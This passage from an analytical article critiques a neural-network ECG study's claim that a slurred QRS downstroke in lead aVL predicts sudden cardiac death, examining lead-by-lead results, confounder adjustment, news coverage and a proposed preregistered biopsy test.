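| V4 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4.1% |
| V5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| V6 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 3.7% |

Lead aVL does not stand out in any of these columns. Seven leads have a higher AUC than aVL for the second difference, and only the network trained on lead III did worse than the aVL network at finding a high-risk group. Obermeyer wrote that the result "challenged our prior belief" and that it almost doesn't matter which lead one uses.

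He still gives aVL a slight advantage. Of the 1.8% of tracings that looked riskiest by the first difference in aVL, 1.4% preceded a sudden death within a year. For the second difference, the rate was 1.6%. That was the highest combined rate of any lead, but the rates for V5 were 1.3% and 1.6%, and a gap of 0.1 percentage points is only about two tracings in a group of about 1,600.

The AUC of 0.58 is also low. Obermeyer considered the negative control's AUC of 0.59 close to guessing, although that figure was for a different outcome. Either aVL feature alone improves on guessing by about a quarter as much as the full network does.

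Someone could defend the claim about aVL by saying that the two differences measure the slur poorly. That may be true, since they are only proxies for it. Cardiologists could test this by scoring the slur itself in every lead, without knowing which patients died. If the slur predicted death much better in aVL than in the other leads, the original claim would regain support. The replies to the referees don't include such a test.

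### Why the leads resemble each other

Part of the similarity comes from how the machine makes the leads. deepsynthbody, a project that generates artificial ECGs, lists the formulas for calculating four leads from two others. For aVL it is

aVL = lead I − 0.5 × lead II

Leads I and II also determine III, aVR and aVF. Anything visible in aVL must come from lead I or lead II, so some agreement among these six leads was inevitable. The six chest leads, V1 to V6, are recorded separately, and V5 and V6 did at least as well as aVL, so the signal is not confined to leads I and II.

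Obermeyer concluded that the features may reflect a diffuse process in the heart muscle. This is a reasonable new hypothesis, but it doesn't follow from the table. The signal is spread across the tracing, but every lead records the electrical activity of the whole heart, so a disturbance in one place can show up in many leads.

Code & Cure say that the published article links the sign's appearance in aVL to the lead's position, facing the left side and base of the heart, where conduction might be disturbed. A local disturbance would explain why the sign stands out in aVL, but if it didn't stand out there, the disturbance could be called diffuse instead. The conduction explanation therefore fits either finding unless someone states what each version rules out.

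### Adjusting for a sign that doctors already knew

A referee pointed out that the missing S wave tends to occur with a block in one branch of the heart's wiring, which turns the electrical axis to the left. Doctors already recognise that block on the tracing, and the slur could have been another sign of it.

Obermeyer had adjusted for the axis from the beginning and now showed the details. The regression also included heart rate and standard measurements such as the duration of the QRS complex. The first difference in aVL still predicted sudden death. A value one standard deviation lower was associated with 0.10 percentage points more sudden deaths a year (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15), compared with an average rate of 0.52%. The axis had an effect of similar size. The second difference no longer clearly predicted sudden death, with an effect of 0.03 points and an interval that included zero.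 Both aVL features still predicted recorded dangerous rhythms.

Whether aVL stands out in this analysis depends on the units. In raw units, aVL's first difference has the largest effect on sudden death of any lead. In standard deviations, which allow a fairer comparison between leads whose values vary by different amounts, it ranks eighth and V5 ranks first. For dangerous rhythms, aVL ranks second to V5. Obermeyer reported both units, although reporting only the raw units would have made aVL look special.

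Two problems limit what the adjustment shows. First, the listed controls do not include age or sex, and an older heart may have both a slower QRS downstroke and a higher risk of sudden death. Second, some patients contributed several tracings. One table in the file lists 538 tracings from 112 patients who died suddenly. If each patient's tracings were nearly identical and the analysis treated them as independent, the true standard errors would be about twice as large, and the aVL result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. It is unclear from the reply whether the analysis allowed for this.

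Obermeyer also considered other known signs. The time from the start of the QRS complex to its peak can predict heart trouble, but this time was not longer in high-risk tracings, and the changes came mostly after the peak. The duration of the whole complex was unrelated to the two differences. These checks make it less likely that the slur is a sign that was already known.

### Grading the three claims

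According to the explanation, the network responds to the slur, the slur predicts sudden death, and scarring causes both. The evidence differs a great deal from claim to claim.

The evidence that the network uses the slur is weak. The edited tracings were optimised to raise its score, so the rise doesn't confirm that it uses the slur, and the single-lead networks show only what information each lead contains. A fair test would slur the wave in real tracings by a fixed amount and compare the effect on the score with that of an equally large change elsewhere in the tracing.

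That test cannot change aVL alone because, by the formula above, any realistic change to aVL also changes at least four of the other five limb leads. Editing only the aVL curve would give the network a tracing that no machine could produce. A test can therefore show whether the network responds to a slurred wave, but hardly whether it responds to the slur in aVL in particular.

Outsiders can't run this test yet because the researchers have not released the network's weights. Obermeyer says they would like to but are unsure how European privacy law applies. The edited tracings in the draft explained the earlier network. The one retrained for the lockbox may respond to different features, so the experiment has to be repeated on it.

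There is moderate evidence that a less steep QRS complex is associated with sudden death in this Swedish region. The association is weak, but it appears in most leads, not just aVL, and partly remains after adjustment.

The good results in the lockbox and abroad are for the score, not the sign. The lead-by-lead and adjusted results in the peer review file come only from the Swedish data that the researchers had already opened. Patient Care Online and Scientific American report the score's performance on other data, but neither reports a test of the sign there. The researchers planned to repeat the "main results" in the lockbox, but did not specify whether the sign was one of them.

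Testing the sign abroad would take little work, since the Taiwanese data are open to researchers and, as Obermeyer notes, anyone can calculate the two differences from any ECG. The Taiwanese data contain only about 67 tracings that preceded a sudden death, so a test on them would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting a feature with an AUC of 0.58. The American data contain over 9,000 tracings followed by a dangerous rhythm, enough to detect even a much weaker association. Researchers running that test should adjust for age and specify the lead in advance.

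News coverage has been more confident. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, says that the slurred downstroke independently predicts sudden death. This is true of one of the two aVL measures after adjustment for other ECG measurements, but readers would probably think the prediction is also independent of age.

Scarring may both slur the wave and cause the deaths, but this is still a hypothesis. It is plausible because scar tissue can slow and scatter electrical signals. Scientific American reports that magnetic resonance scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse scarring. Obermeyer calls this finding preliminary, and nobody has confirmed it with biopsies of heart muscle.

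The scans are also weak evidence because the network had rated these patients high-risk, and it is unclear from the account whether they had the slur. Doctors tend to order such scans when they are already worried about a patient's heart, and scarring is common in diseased hearts. It would be better to compare people with and without the slur who were scanned for the same reason. Even then, the slur could be a harmless by-product of scarring that kills in some other way.

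Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the study and wrote a commentary on it, told Scientific American that the researchers had extracted new knowledge from an AI model. That is a fair description of the score, but the new knowledge from the sign so far is that the later part of the QRS complex deserves attention.

### A biopsy test for the scarring explanation

A biopsy study could test the diffuse version of the explanation, because doctors usually take samples from the wall between the ventricles, away from the left base of the heart. If scarring is spread throughout the muscle, it should appear there too. With invented but plausible numbers, the researchers could register this claim before anyone compares the tracings with the tissue:

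*Among adults aged 40 to 79 who have a heart biopsy for clinical reasons, people with a slurred wave in lead aVL have at least 2 percentage points more scar tissue in the sample than people without one.*

A program would calculate the first difference in aVL from the last tracing before the biopsy, using the published formula. The lowest quarter of values would count as slurred and the highest quarter as not slurred. The researchers would match the two groups for age, sex, electrical axis, LVEF and the reason for the biopsy. Pathologists who had not seen the tracings would measure the share of scar in each sample. The researchers could not switch to V5 if the results in aVL did not support the explanation.

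Suppose that this share has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and that each group contains 150 people. The standard error of the gap is then

6 × √(2 / 150) = 0.69 percentage points

If the true gap is 4 points, the study has about an 82% chance of producing a 95% confidence interval entirely above 2, which would support the claim. If there is no gap, it has the same chance of producing an interval entirely below 2. That result would refute the claim that diffuse scarring of at least this size accompanies the slur, even if the slur still predicted sudden death. Anyone who then proposed scarring only at the left base of the heart would need to predict what tissue from that spot will show and test that prediction in other patients.
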